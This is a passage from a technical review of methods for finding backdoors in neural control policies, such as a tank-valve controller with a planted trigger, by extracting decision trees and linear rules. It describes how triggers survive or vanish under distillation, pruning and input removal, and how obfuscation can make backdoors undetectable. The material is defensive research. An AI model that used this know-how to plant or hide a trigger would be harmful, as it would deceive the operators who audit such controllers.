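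Because training has only a small effect, most boundaries also reflect the network's size and random starting weights more than anything it learned. The number of leaves in an exact tree is therefore a poor measure of how complicated the controller's behavior is. Cohan and colleagues studied mainly cyclic movement and only clean policies, so it is unknown whether a backdoor noticeably changes the number of regions near its trigger.

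Orfanos and Lelis counted the activation patterns that policies with 32 hidden units visited over 100 episodes. The counts ranged from roughly 190 on the swimmer to roughly 5,000 on a two-legged walker, out of 2³² (about 4 billion) patterns possible in principle. A few thousand laws can thus describe everything a policy does in ordinary operation, although the network contains many more.

### Keeping the network small enough to convert

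One way to avoid an enormous tree is to train a small network. Many reinforcement-learning methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Only the actor controls the machine, so Orfanos and Lelis's method, RES, uses a large critic, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and a very small actor, which is converted into an if-then-else program.

RES gives every hidden unit its own level in the tree, so six units produce at most 64 leaves. For continuous commands, each leaf contains a linear law for each motor. The table compares the average return of these exact trees with that of VIPER's trees, which also had at most six tests on any path. The last column is for policies with 32 units, after the researchers removed every branch the policy didn't visit.

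| Task | VIPER | RES, 6 units, exact | RES, 32 units, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.2 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
| Two-legged walker (Walker2d) | 771 | 4,797 | 5,238 |
| Hopper | 1,165 | 3,715 | 3,749 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,763 | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Ant | 3,708 | 4,263 | 5,665 |
| Swimmer | 363 | 366 | 271 |
| Bipedal walker | 193 | 297 | 301 |
| Pendulum | −186 | −137 | −142 |

Six units were enough for good control on most of these tasks, though the larger actor did much better on the half-cheetah and the ant. Exact conversion is therefore realistic for some machines with many sensor readings, if someone designs the controller for conversion. It would also help an operator who trains a policy in an untrusted simulator. Training there could still introduce a backdoor into the small actor, but the exact tree would include the backdoor too.

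The pruned trees lack this protection. Orfanos and Lelis remove unvisited branches because this has little effect on performance, and they call the result an approximation. Like visit-based pruning of a distilled tree, this step can delete the branch that handles a rare trigger.

Monke and colleagues' program, RENTT, has a similar weakness, although it is described as an exact conversion. To save time and memory, it builds only the branches whose activation patterns occur in the training data. The laws in those branches are exact, but the tree has no branch for a pattern that the data never produced, though the program can add one later if the pattern appears. A missing branch at least shows the inspector that nobody has examined that part of the network, whereas a CART tree returns an answer for every state, however far it is from the data.

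Copying a large network into a small one and then converting the copy doesn't solve the problem either, because the copying step can lose the backdoor. The tree would then match the small network exactly but omit the original's backdoor.

### Training a set of linear laws from the start

In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues fix the regions before training. They divide the state space into a grid of cells and add a layer that replaces each state with the limits of its cell. The rest of the network receives only those limits and outputs the coefficients of a linear law, which the controller applies to the actual state. Every state in a cell gets the same coefficients, so the policy has exactly one law per cell. The operator extracts all the laws by querying the network once in each cell, which took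 less than 0.05 seconds in the experiments.

In a two-reading example with both readings between −2 and 2, the grid has four cells. The law for the cell where both readings are negative is approximately

command = −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂,

and the law for the cell where both are positive is −0.30 − 1.90x₁ − 1.94x₂. All four laws are similar, and a control engineer could check them in a few minutes.

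The researchers increased the number of cells until a policy reached the required reward. CartPole needed 16 cells, and a quadrotor drone with 12 readings needed one. With a constant command in each cell instead of a linear law, the same tasks needed 254 and 412 cells. Training took somewhat longer than for ordinary networks, but the policies earned similar rewards. Verification was up to 438 times faster than with an existing tool for ordinary networks. For the quadrotor, the new method covered 15 time steps in 1,054 seconds, while the existing tools covered two before their two-hour limit. The new method and the existing tools verified different policies trained for the same task, so part of the difference may come from the policies.

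A coarse grid also limits what a backdoor can look like. If the tank's controller used this design with each reading's range cut in half, it would have 16 cells, and the trigger region would lie in the interior of one of them. As shown earlier, a single linear law can't represent such a region, so the controller could not contain this backdoor. A planted action would have to fill a whole cell or the part of a cell on one side of a flat boundary, and an inspector would have only 16 laws to check. A finer grid weakens this protection. With 20 divisions per reading, there would be 160,000 laws, and the trigger could occupy whole cells exactly.

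Neither this design nor a small actor helps with a large network the operator has already bought. The operator would have to require either one from the vendor before training starts.

### From a complete tree to a readable one

An exact tree with thousands of leaves contains every rule the network follows, including the backdoor, but it is too large for anyone to understand by reading. Even a single leaf can be long. Gaines and Bi prove that a linear region has, on average, at most twice as many sides as there are readings, whatever the network's width and depth. In the tank's four-dimensional space, that means up to eight inequalities per region on average, each with four weights and a threshold. If the valve command is continuous, the region's control law adds five more numbers, for a total of about 45.

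At that rate, 10,000 regions take 450,000 numbers to describe. A network for the tank with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 4,500 weights and constants, so the exact tree would be about 100 times longer than the list of weights. The tree is still more useful, because each leaf describes what happens in a definite set of states. But its tests combine all the readings, and a condition such as 0.31 × level − 0.12 × inflow + 0.44 × temperature > 0.27 is hard for most people to interpret.

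Monke and colleagues acknowledge that these trees may be too complex to understand. To address this, they calculate how much each reading contributes to the output for single decisions, parts of the state space or all the data. These calculations are exact, but an average over all the data can hide a rare trigger, as a fidelity score can.

Merging leaves is a better way to shorten the tree, and some merges don't change the policy. In Chang and colleagues' example, the leaves for x₁ ≤ 0 and for x₁ between 0 and 0.001 both take action 1. Merging them reduces the tree to one rule, which takes action 3 if x₁ exceeds 0.001 and action 1 otherwise. For continuous commands, adjacent regions with the same linear formula can also be merged without changing the function, as *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022) notes in a proof.

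For a valve that is either open or closed, this kind of merging could remove most of the tree, because thousands of leaves share two actions. The states where the tank's valve is open form one connected area with a hole where the trigger region is. No single list of inequalities can describe an area with a hole, but an ordered list of rules can describe it if the exception comes first, as it does in the short program for the tank.

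Finding the shortest such list may be difficult, but a program can propose rules by any method, including distillation, and check each one against the exact leaves. A poor search produces a list that is longer than necessary but still correct.

Continuous commands are harder, because neighboring regions rarely have exactly the same law. Merging them then requires a tolerance. When ORCAID merges leaves, it judges the fit on sampled states, so a small region with a very different command can disappear. With exact regions, the program can check the largest error instead. Within one region, the difference between the network's law and a proposed replacement is itself linear, so two linear programs find its highest and lowest values. The program accepts the merge only if

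|network(s) − replacement(s)| ≤ ε for every state s in every region it combines.

Each check has to compare the new formula with the network's original laws. If it used an already merged formula instead, small errors could add up over many merges and exceed ε. Under this rule, a planted command that differs from the surrounding behavior by more than ε in even one state will block the merge, however small its region is. A large ε could still allow a merge that absorbs a weak planted action.

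A program can also use the exact leaves to find everywhere a network and a simple surrogate disagree. For example, if the surrogate opens the valve whenever the level exceeds 0.5, the program can collect every leaf, or part of a leaf, where the network does something else. This gives the exact boundaries of the disagreements without probes. The disagreements will also include the surrogate's ordinary copying errors.

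If a network is too large to convert whole, the same algorithm can be applied to a small box of states, such as those around a disagreement that sampling has already found. The resulting tree is as complete within the box as a full conversion would be, but the operator must still rely on samples for states outside it.

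## Reading the extracted rules for signs of a backdoor

Even when a surrogate or an exact conversion has captured the harmful rule, someone still has to recognize it among hundreds of others. A reader can judge a rule only by its shape, its effect and whether there is a good reason for it, and some legitimate rules look as odd as harmful ones.

### The tank's harmful rule beside an emergency shutdown

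In the tank's tree, the path to the harmful leaf comes down to one rule:

- If level is 0.60–0.65, inflow is 0.30–0.35 and temperature is 0.80–0.85, keep the valve closed.

Now suppose the tank also has a legitimate emergency rule. A pump carries the liquid away through a pipe below the valve, and very hot liquid damages the pipe if the pump stops. The network has therefore learned a second exception:

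- If temperature is above 0.95 and pump power is below 0.05, keep the valve closed.

| Mark | Harmful rule | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible readings where it overrides the normal rule | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Action in neighboring states | Open on every side | Open at lower temperatures or higher pump power |
| Visits in ordinary operation | None | Almost none |
| Bounds | A lower and an upper bound on each reading | Each range runs to the end of the scale |
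| Physical reason | None apparent | Protects the pipe |

Both rules are narrow, reverse the normal action and almost never apply, so those three traits don't distinguish them. The bounds are more informative, because a danger usually gets worse as a reading becomes more extreme, so a protective rule normally continues to the end of the scale. It is hard to think of a reason to keep the valve shut at a temperature of 0.84 and open it at 0.86. But some motors have to avoid a band of speeds at which the machine vibrates, and an attacker could choose a trigger that runs to the end of each scale.

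A narrow leaf is only weak evidence of a backdoor in a large tree. One of the building-control trees described below has 1,646 leaves, so its average leaf covers about 0.06% of the possible readings, five times as much as the tank's trigger region. If a tree is grown only from ordinary rollouts, every leaf contains at least one state that occurred in operation. A leaf without visits can appear only if the training data included other states, and the inspector has to count visits in a separate recording of ordinary operation.

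The inspector can also run paired simulations, like those used for disagreements, to compare the rule's action with that of neighboring leaves. In the trigger region, opening the valve as the neighboring leaves do drains the tank properly, so the harmful rule has no visible benefit. Overriding the emergency rule would damage the pipe, but the simulator shows this only if it models pipe damage. If it doesn't, the emergency rule looks as pointless as the backdoor, and only an engineer who knows the plant can explain it.

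### A fault in the tree may be absent from the network

A surrogate can also contain faults of its own. Bastani and colleagues found one in a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a screen and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions and the paddle's position. Both the network and the 31-node tree distilled from it played perfectly in tests.

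They then tried to prove that the tree never loses. The ball's vertical speed never falls below a minimum, so they only had to show that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. Because the tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, they could write this claim as linear inequalities and use a solver to search for a starting state that violates it.

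The solver found that the paddle can move back and forth and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The researchers traced the failure to a region where the tree took a clearly poor action, and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle slightly also fixed the failure. After either repair, the solver proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses.

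The original network didn't lose from that starting state, so the fault came from copying, and an inspector who reported it as a flaw in the network would have been wrong. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't know whether the network loses from other starting states. The later proof applies only to the repaired tree and doesn't show that the network is safe.

Before raising an alarm, an inspector should therefore query the network throughout the suspicious leaf. If the network takes the rule's action in all of 1,000 random states there, the inspector can be 95% confident that it does so in at least 99.7% of the leaf. If it usually takes the neighboring action, the rule is a copying error. If it takes each action in part of the leaf, the leaf may overlap only part of a trigger region, and a few hundred more queries around the leaf's edges would show where that region ends.

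Another calculation from the same paper shows how easily someone could set off a confirmed rule. For an ordinary state s₀ and a given leaf, a linear program finds the smallest ε for which some state s in the leaf satisfies

|sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i.

Suppose the tank has a level of 0.62, an inflow of 0.33 and a temperature of 0.70. The nearest edge of the harmful leaf is 0.10 away in temperature alone, so anyone who controls the heater could reach it. Bastani and colleagues used this calculation to measure how large a disturbance a decision can withstand. On their 769-node Pong tree, it took under three seconds at each of five states. Checking a network took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of those states and hit the one-hour limit at the fifth.

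### Checking every path against operating rules

An inspector can also test paths against the plant's requirements, without having to judge whether a rule looks odd. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) did this for heating and cooling in a simulated five-zone building.

The researchers' decision tree copies a planner, not a policy network. The planner uses a learned model of the building to compare 1,000 random sequences of temperature settings, each 20 steps long, and applies the first setting of the best one. Because the sequences are random, the planner can choose different settings under the same conditions. At one moment in a test day, it chose the highest heating setting, 22 °C, and the lowest, 15 °C, in more than 10% of runs each. The researchers therefore ran it repeatedly in each state and trained the tree on its most frequent choice in each. They took the states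 from historical records and added a little noise.

They then checked the tree as follows:

1. For each leaf, combine the tests on its path into one range per reading.
2. If the leaf covers rooms above the comfort range, require a setting below the room's temperature.
3. If it covers rooms below the comfort range, require a setting above the room's temperature.
4. If a leaf fails, replace its setting with the middle of the comfort range, which in winter is 20 to 23.5 °C.

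All 599 leaves of the Pittsburgh tree passed, while 88 of the 1,646 leaves of the Tucson tree failed. All 88 covered rooms that were too cold, and their settings would not have warmed the rooms. No simple requirement exists for rooms already within the comfort range, so An and colleagues used sampling to estimate how often the temperature would stay in that range. The estimates were 94.6% for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson.

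This check covers paths that ordinary operation never uses, so it is well suited to finding rare triggers. In the tank example, an engineer might require the valve to be open at any level above 0.55 unless the emergency condition holds. The harmful leaf violates that requirement, even if it covers very few states. If the tree is an exact conversion of the network, passing the check also proves that the network meets the requirement.

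However, extracted rules can be wrong without a backdoor. In the Tucson result, more than 5% of the leaves acted in the wrong direction although nobody had planted a backdoor, probably because of noise in the planner's choices or too little data. An inspector who treated every violation as a backdoor would have raised 88 false alarms.

As written, the method tests only leaves that lie entirely outside the comfort range, so it would skip a leaf covering rooms from 19 to 21 °C. It would also miss a planted rule that breaks no stated requirement, such as one that wastes energy by overheating a comfortable room. Correcting a leaf helps only if the operator runs the tree, as An and colleagues intended, rather than the original neural policy.

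### Isolating trigger readings with SHINE

SHINE, a defense that Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, looks for the trigger in the policy's own behavior and doesn't need a complete set of rules. According to Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it has four steps:

1. Record rollouts in an environment where the trigger occurs.
2. Use an explanation method to find the time steps at which the trigger was probably active.
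3. Find the features of the observation that were important to the policy's decisions in all of those steps, and treat them as the trigger.
4. Retrain the policy so that these features no longer cause the planted action, while preserving its performance in a clean environment.

Explanation methods for step 2 measure how much each moment matters to the result. StateMask, one method that Cheng and colleagues describe, trains a second network to replace the policy's action with a random one as often as possible without changing the final reward. The moments when it can't replace the action are the critical ones. Methods for step 3 measure how much each part of the observation matters, for example by altering a group of pixels and recording how the action changes.

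In the tank example, step 2 should pick out the moments when the valve stayed shut and the level kept rising. Step 3 should then select level, inflow and temperature and leave out pump power. With a tree, an inspector could read those three names from the path.

SHINE's first step has nothing to explain in recordings of the tank's ordinary operation, because the three trigger readings never occur together there. The method therefore doesn't help an auditor who has only clean recordings. It suits an operator who has already seen the controller misbehave and wants to know why, or who suspects that a particular environment contains the trigger.

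*BehaviorGuard* (2026) compares SHINE with its own method, which monitors a running policy for unusual action probabilities. The scores below measure recovered performance, where 0 means no improvement over the triggered policy and 1 means performance equal to the clean policy's.

| Type of backdoor | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Attack that keeps its changes to the reward within limits | 0.72 | 1.09 |
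| Trigger spread over four time steps, one agent | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Trigger made of a sequence of actions, cooperating agents | 0.84 | 0.95 |

SHINE matched the newer method on standard attacks and did worse on the other three. The paper attributes the worse results to SHINE's difficulty identifying the trigger when rewards look normal or the pattern extends over time. SHINE took 6.75 hours, including nearly five to reconstruct the trigger, while the newer method took 35 minutes.

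The rival method's developers ran this comparison, so the results call for some caution. The scores measure how well the repaired policy performed, but an auditor would want to know whether SHINE named the right features. A policy can recover even if the reconstructed trigger is only roughly right. Most of the single-agent tests used Atari screens, where a trigger is a visible patch, so they provide little evidence about triggers made from combinations of ordinary sensor readings.

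### Whether people can read the rules

This inspection assumes that a person can follow the extracted rules. Two related studies tested this assumption with a decision tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues later recruited 50 participants. In both studies, participants received the tree and four game states and had to work out which action the tree would take in each. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

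The later paper shows the answers, times and ratings only in charts. It also seems to have reused the tree from the 2025 paper for its four questions. The questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit that tree's thresholds, but the tree printed in the later paper starts by comparing feature 13 with 0.81.

The task was to follow one path from top to bottom, which requires only a few numerical comparisons. An inspector has the harder job of reading all the paths and deciding which ones shouldn't be there. Neither study planted a harmful rule, asked people to find one, or asked them to predict what the original network would do. Both papers list testing only one game and one kind of surrogate as a limitation.

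The features were also hard to interpret because a neural network had compressed each game screen into 16 numbers with no known meaning. A participant could check whether feature 12 exceeded 14,173 but couldn't tell whether that was a sensible reason to turn left. The tank's readings have names and units, which should make its rules easier to judge.

High trust ratings would be poor evidence, because readers might well trust a tree more if it has lost the backdoor. Such a tree is shorter and looks more sensible than one that has kept it. A better experiment would give engineers several trees for a familiar machine, plant a harmful rule in half of them, and count how many planted rules the engineers find and how many legitimate rules they flag.

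There is some evidence that experts can find and correct unwanted behavior in readable policies. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which distills a network into a tree and converts the tree into a short Python program. Kohler and colleagues report that people could edit these programs to correct misaligned behavior in Atari games. They focus on shortcuts, where a policy relies on a coincidence in its training environment instead of learning the intended task.

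Two design choices make these programs easier to read. The states list the positions of objects on the screen instead of pixels, and each test uses either one reading or the difference between two. For example, subtracting a player's previous position from the current one shows how the player is moving. With at most 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games, but they failed to control two simulated walking robots.

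Shortcuts complicate the search for backdoors because they too may lack a physical justification. A rule that depends on an irrelevant object could be a planted trigger or an accident of training, and the rule alone isn't enough to tell which. An operator may not need to know before taking the controller out of service, but the answer matters when they decide whether to trust the supplier's other products.

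INTERPRETER could also hide a trigger, because it removes readings that don't change before it grows the tree. This step reduced the inputs for one game from 172 to 54. Rathbun and colleagues' simulator attack used an extra flag that never changes in normal operation. INTERPRETER would remove that flag, so the tree would not show the backdoor. An inspector should therefore keep a list of the removed readings and vary each of them when querying the network.

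### What the theory of backdoor defense proves

Experiments can show only that a method worked on the backdoors someone tried. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, instead ask which kinds of function a defender can protect against every possible attacker. They study functions that answer 0 or 1, which could stand for a closed and an open valve. Their definition is a game:

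1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* of the same type. It must give the wrong answer at x* and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger.
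5. The defender examines the function and the input, and has to tell which pair it is.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class of functions is defendable if some method wins nearly always, whatever the attacker does.

The trigger in step 2 must be random. If the attacker could choose it first, the "clean" function could already treat that input as an exception, and the "backdoored" function could lack the exception. Neither version would look more natural than the other. The tank's legitimate emergency rule raises the same difficulty, since a missing exception can be as harmful as an added one.

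#### Detection by distillation and voting

If computing time is unlimited, the best possible chance of winning is roughly 1 − c·d·ε, where c is a constant and d is the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible the functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. Rigid functions are easier to defend because an isolated exception stands out from the rest of the function.

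The winning method is a form of distillation. The defender learns a new function from about 1/(5ε) random samples of the suspect function, uses it to predict the answer at the given input, and repeats this many times with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer, the defender flags the input. In the tank example, ε is 1/8,000, so each copy learns from 1,600 samples, and there is an 82% chance that none of them comes from the trigger region. The copies therefore mostly predict an open valve at the trigger, while the network keeps it closed.

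This defense works because copying loses rare behavior, the same loss that makes a surrogate a misleading description of the policy. The proof gives a theoretical basis for using a clean surrogate as a reference and suggests that several small surrogates are safer than one.

#### Why decision trees are easy to defend

Christiano and colleagues prove that a much faster method works for decision trees in which each test reads one bit of the input and all input bit strings are equally likely. The defender counts the tests on the input's path through the tree and flags the input if there are too many.

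This works because a leaf reached after k tests covers a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the clean tree and one at depth m in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree wherever those leaves overlap, which is at least a share 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵐ⁾ of inputs. The attacker may change the output on only a share ε of inputs, so k + m must be at least log₂(1/ε).

For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and an ε of 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion), the two depths must add up to at least 40, so at least one is 20 or more. In the clean tree, a random input has at most a 1,000/2²⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of reaching a leaf that deep. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and a defender who raises the alarm at depth 20 is rarely wrong.

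For a tank or vehicle, the natural equivalent of a leaf's depth is the share of states the leaf covers, because sensor thresholds don't halve the possible readings as tests on bits do. In the tank's seven-test tree, the harmful leaf covers 0.0125% of the readings and the next smallest covers 0.075%. Flagging leaves that cover less than 0.05% would therefore flag only the harmful one.

#### Functions that can hide their workings

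The result is very different for Boolean circuits, a class that includes essentially any program that runs in reasonable time. Even with the complete code and the trigger, the defender may be unable to do noticeably better than guessing.

An attacker can hide a backdoor through obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it gives the same answers but its workings are unreadable. With a strong enough obfuscator, no efficient method can distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs that always give the same answers. An exception for one input, the trigger, then leaves no visible trace in the code. The defender also can't predict the correct answer at the trigger by learning from other inputs, because the attacker can use a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key.

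The proof assumes that such obfuscators exist, along with functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely accept the second assumption, and in 2021 a team built an obfuscator based on well-studied problems. A defender with unlimited computing time could still win, because an exception at a single input is tiny compared with the flexibility of the class.

A large enough neural network can compute any such circuit, so no efficient test can work for every network. The theorem doesn't show that trained controllers are obfuscated, and it matters little in practice for small ones. If each of the tank's four sensors reports one of 256 values, there are about 4.3 billion possible states. A computer making a million queries per second could try them all in 72 minutes, even if the weights were unreadable, but it could not try them all with 17 such sensors.

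#### Which assumptions hold for an auditor

| Assumption in the theory | Situation of an auditor reading a surrogate |
|---|---|
| The defender can examine the whole function | True of the surrogate, and of the network if the operator has its weights |
| The backdoor affects few inputs | True for rare triggers, but not for common ones |
| The defender has one particular input to judge | False, because the auditor doesn't know where the trigger is |
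| Chance picks the trigger | False, because a real attacker can choose a convenient one |
| The attacker altered the tree itself | False, because the attacker altered a network, and the tree may not have copied the change |
| For the tree result, all inputs are equally likely | True of uniform probes, but not of ordinary operation |

Christiano and colleagues focus on judging single inputs because Goldwasser and others had already shown that backdoors can be undetectable when the defender has only the model. Their method is therefore closer to monitoring a running controller than to auditing one before installation.

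An auditor could apply the leaf-size test to every leaf, but the guarantee would no longer hold. The proof shows only that a random input rarely reaches a small leaf in a clean tree, and a clean tree can still have small leaves. The 0.05% limit that isolates the tank's harmful rule would probably flag hundreds of leaves in the Tucson tree, and someone would still have to find out what each one is for.
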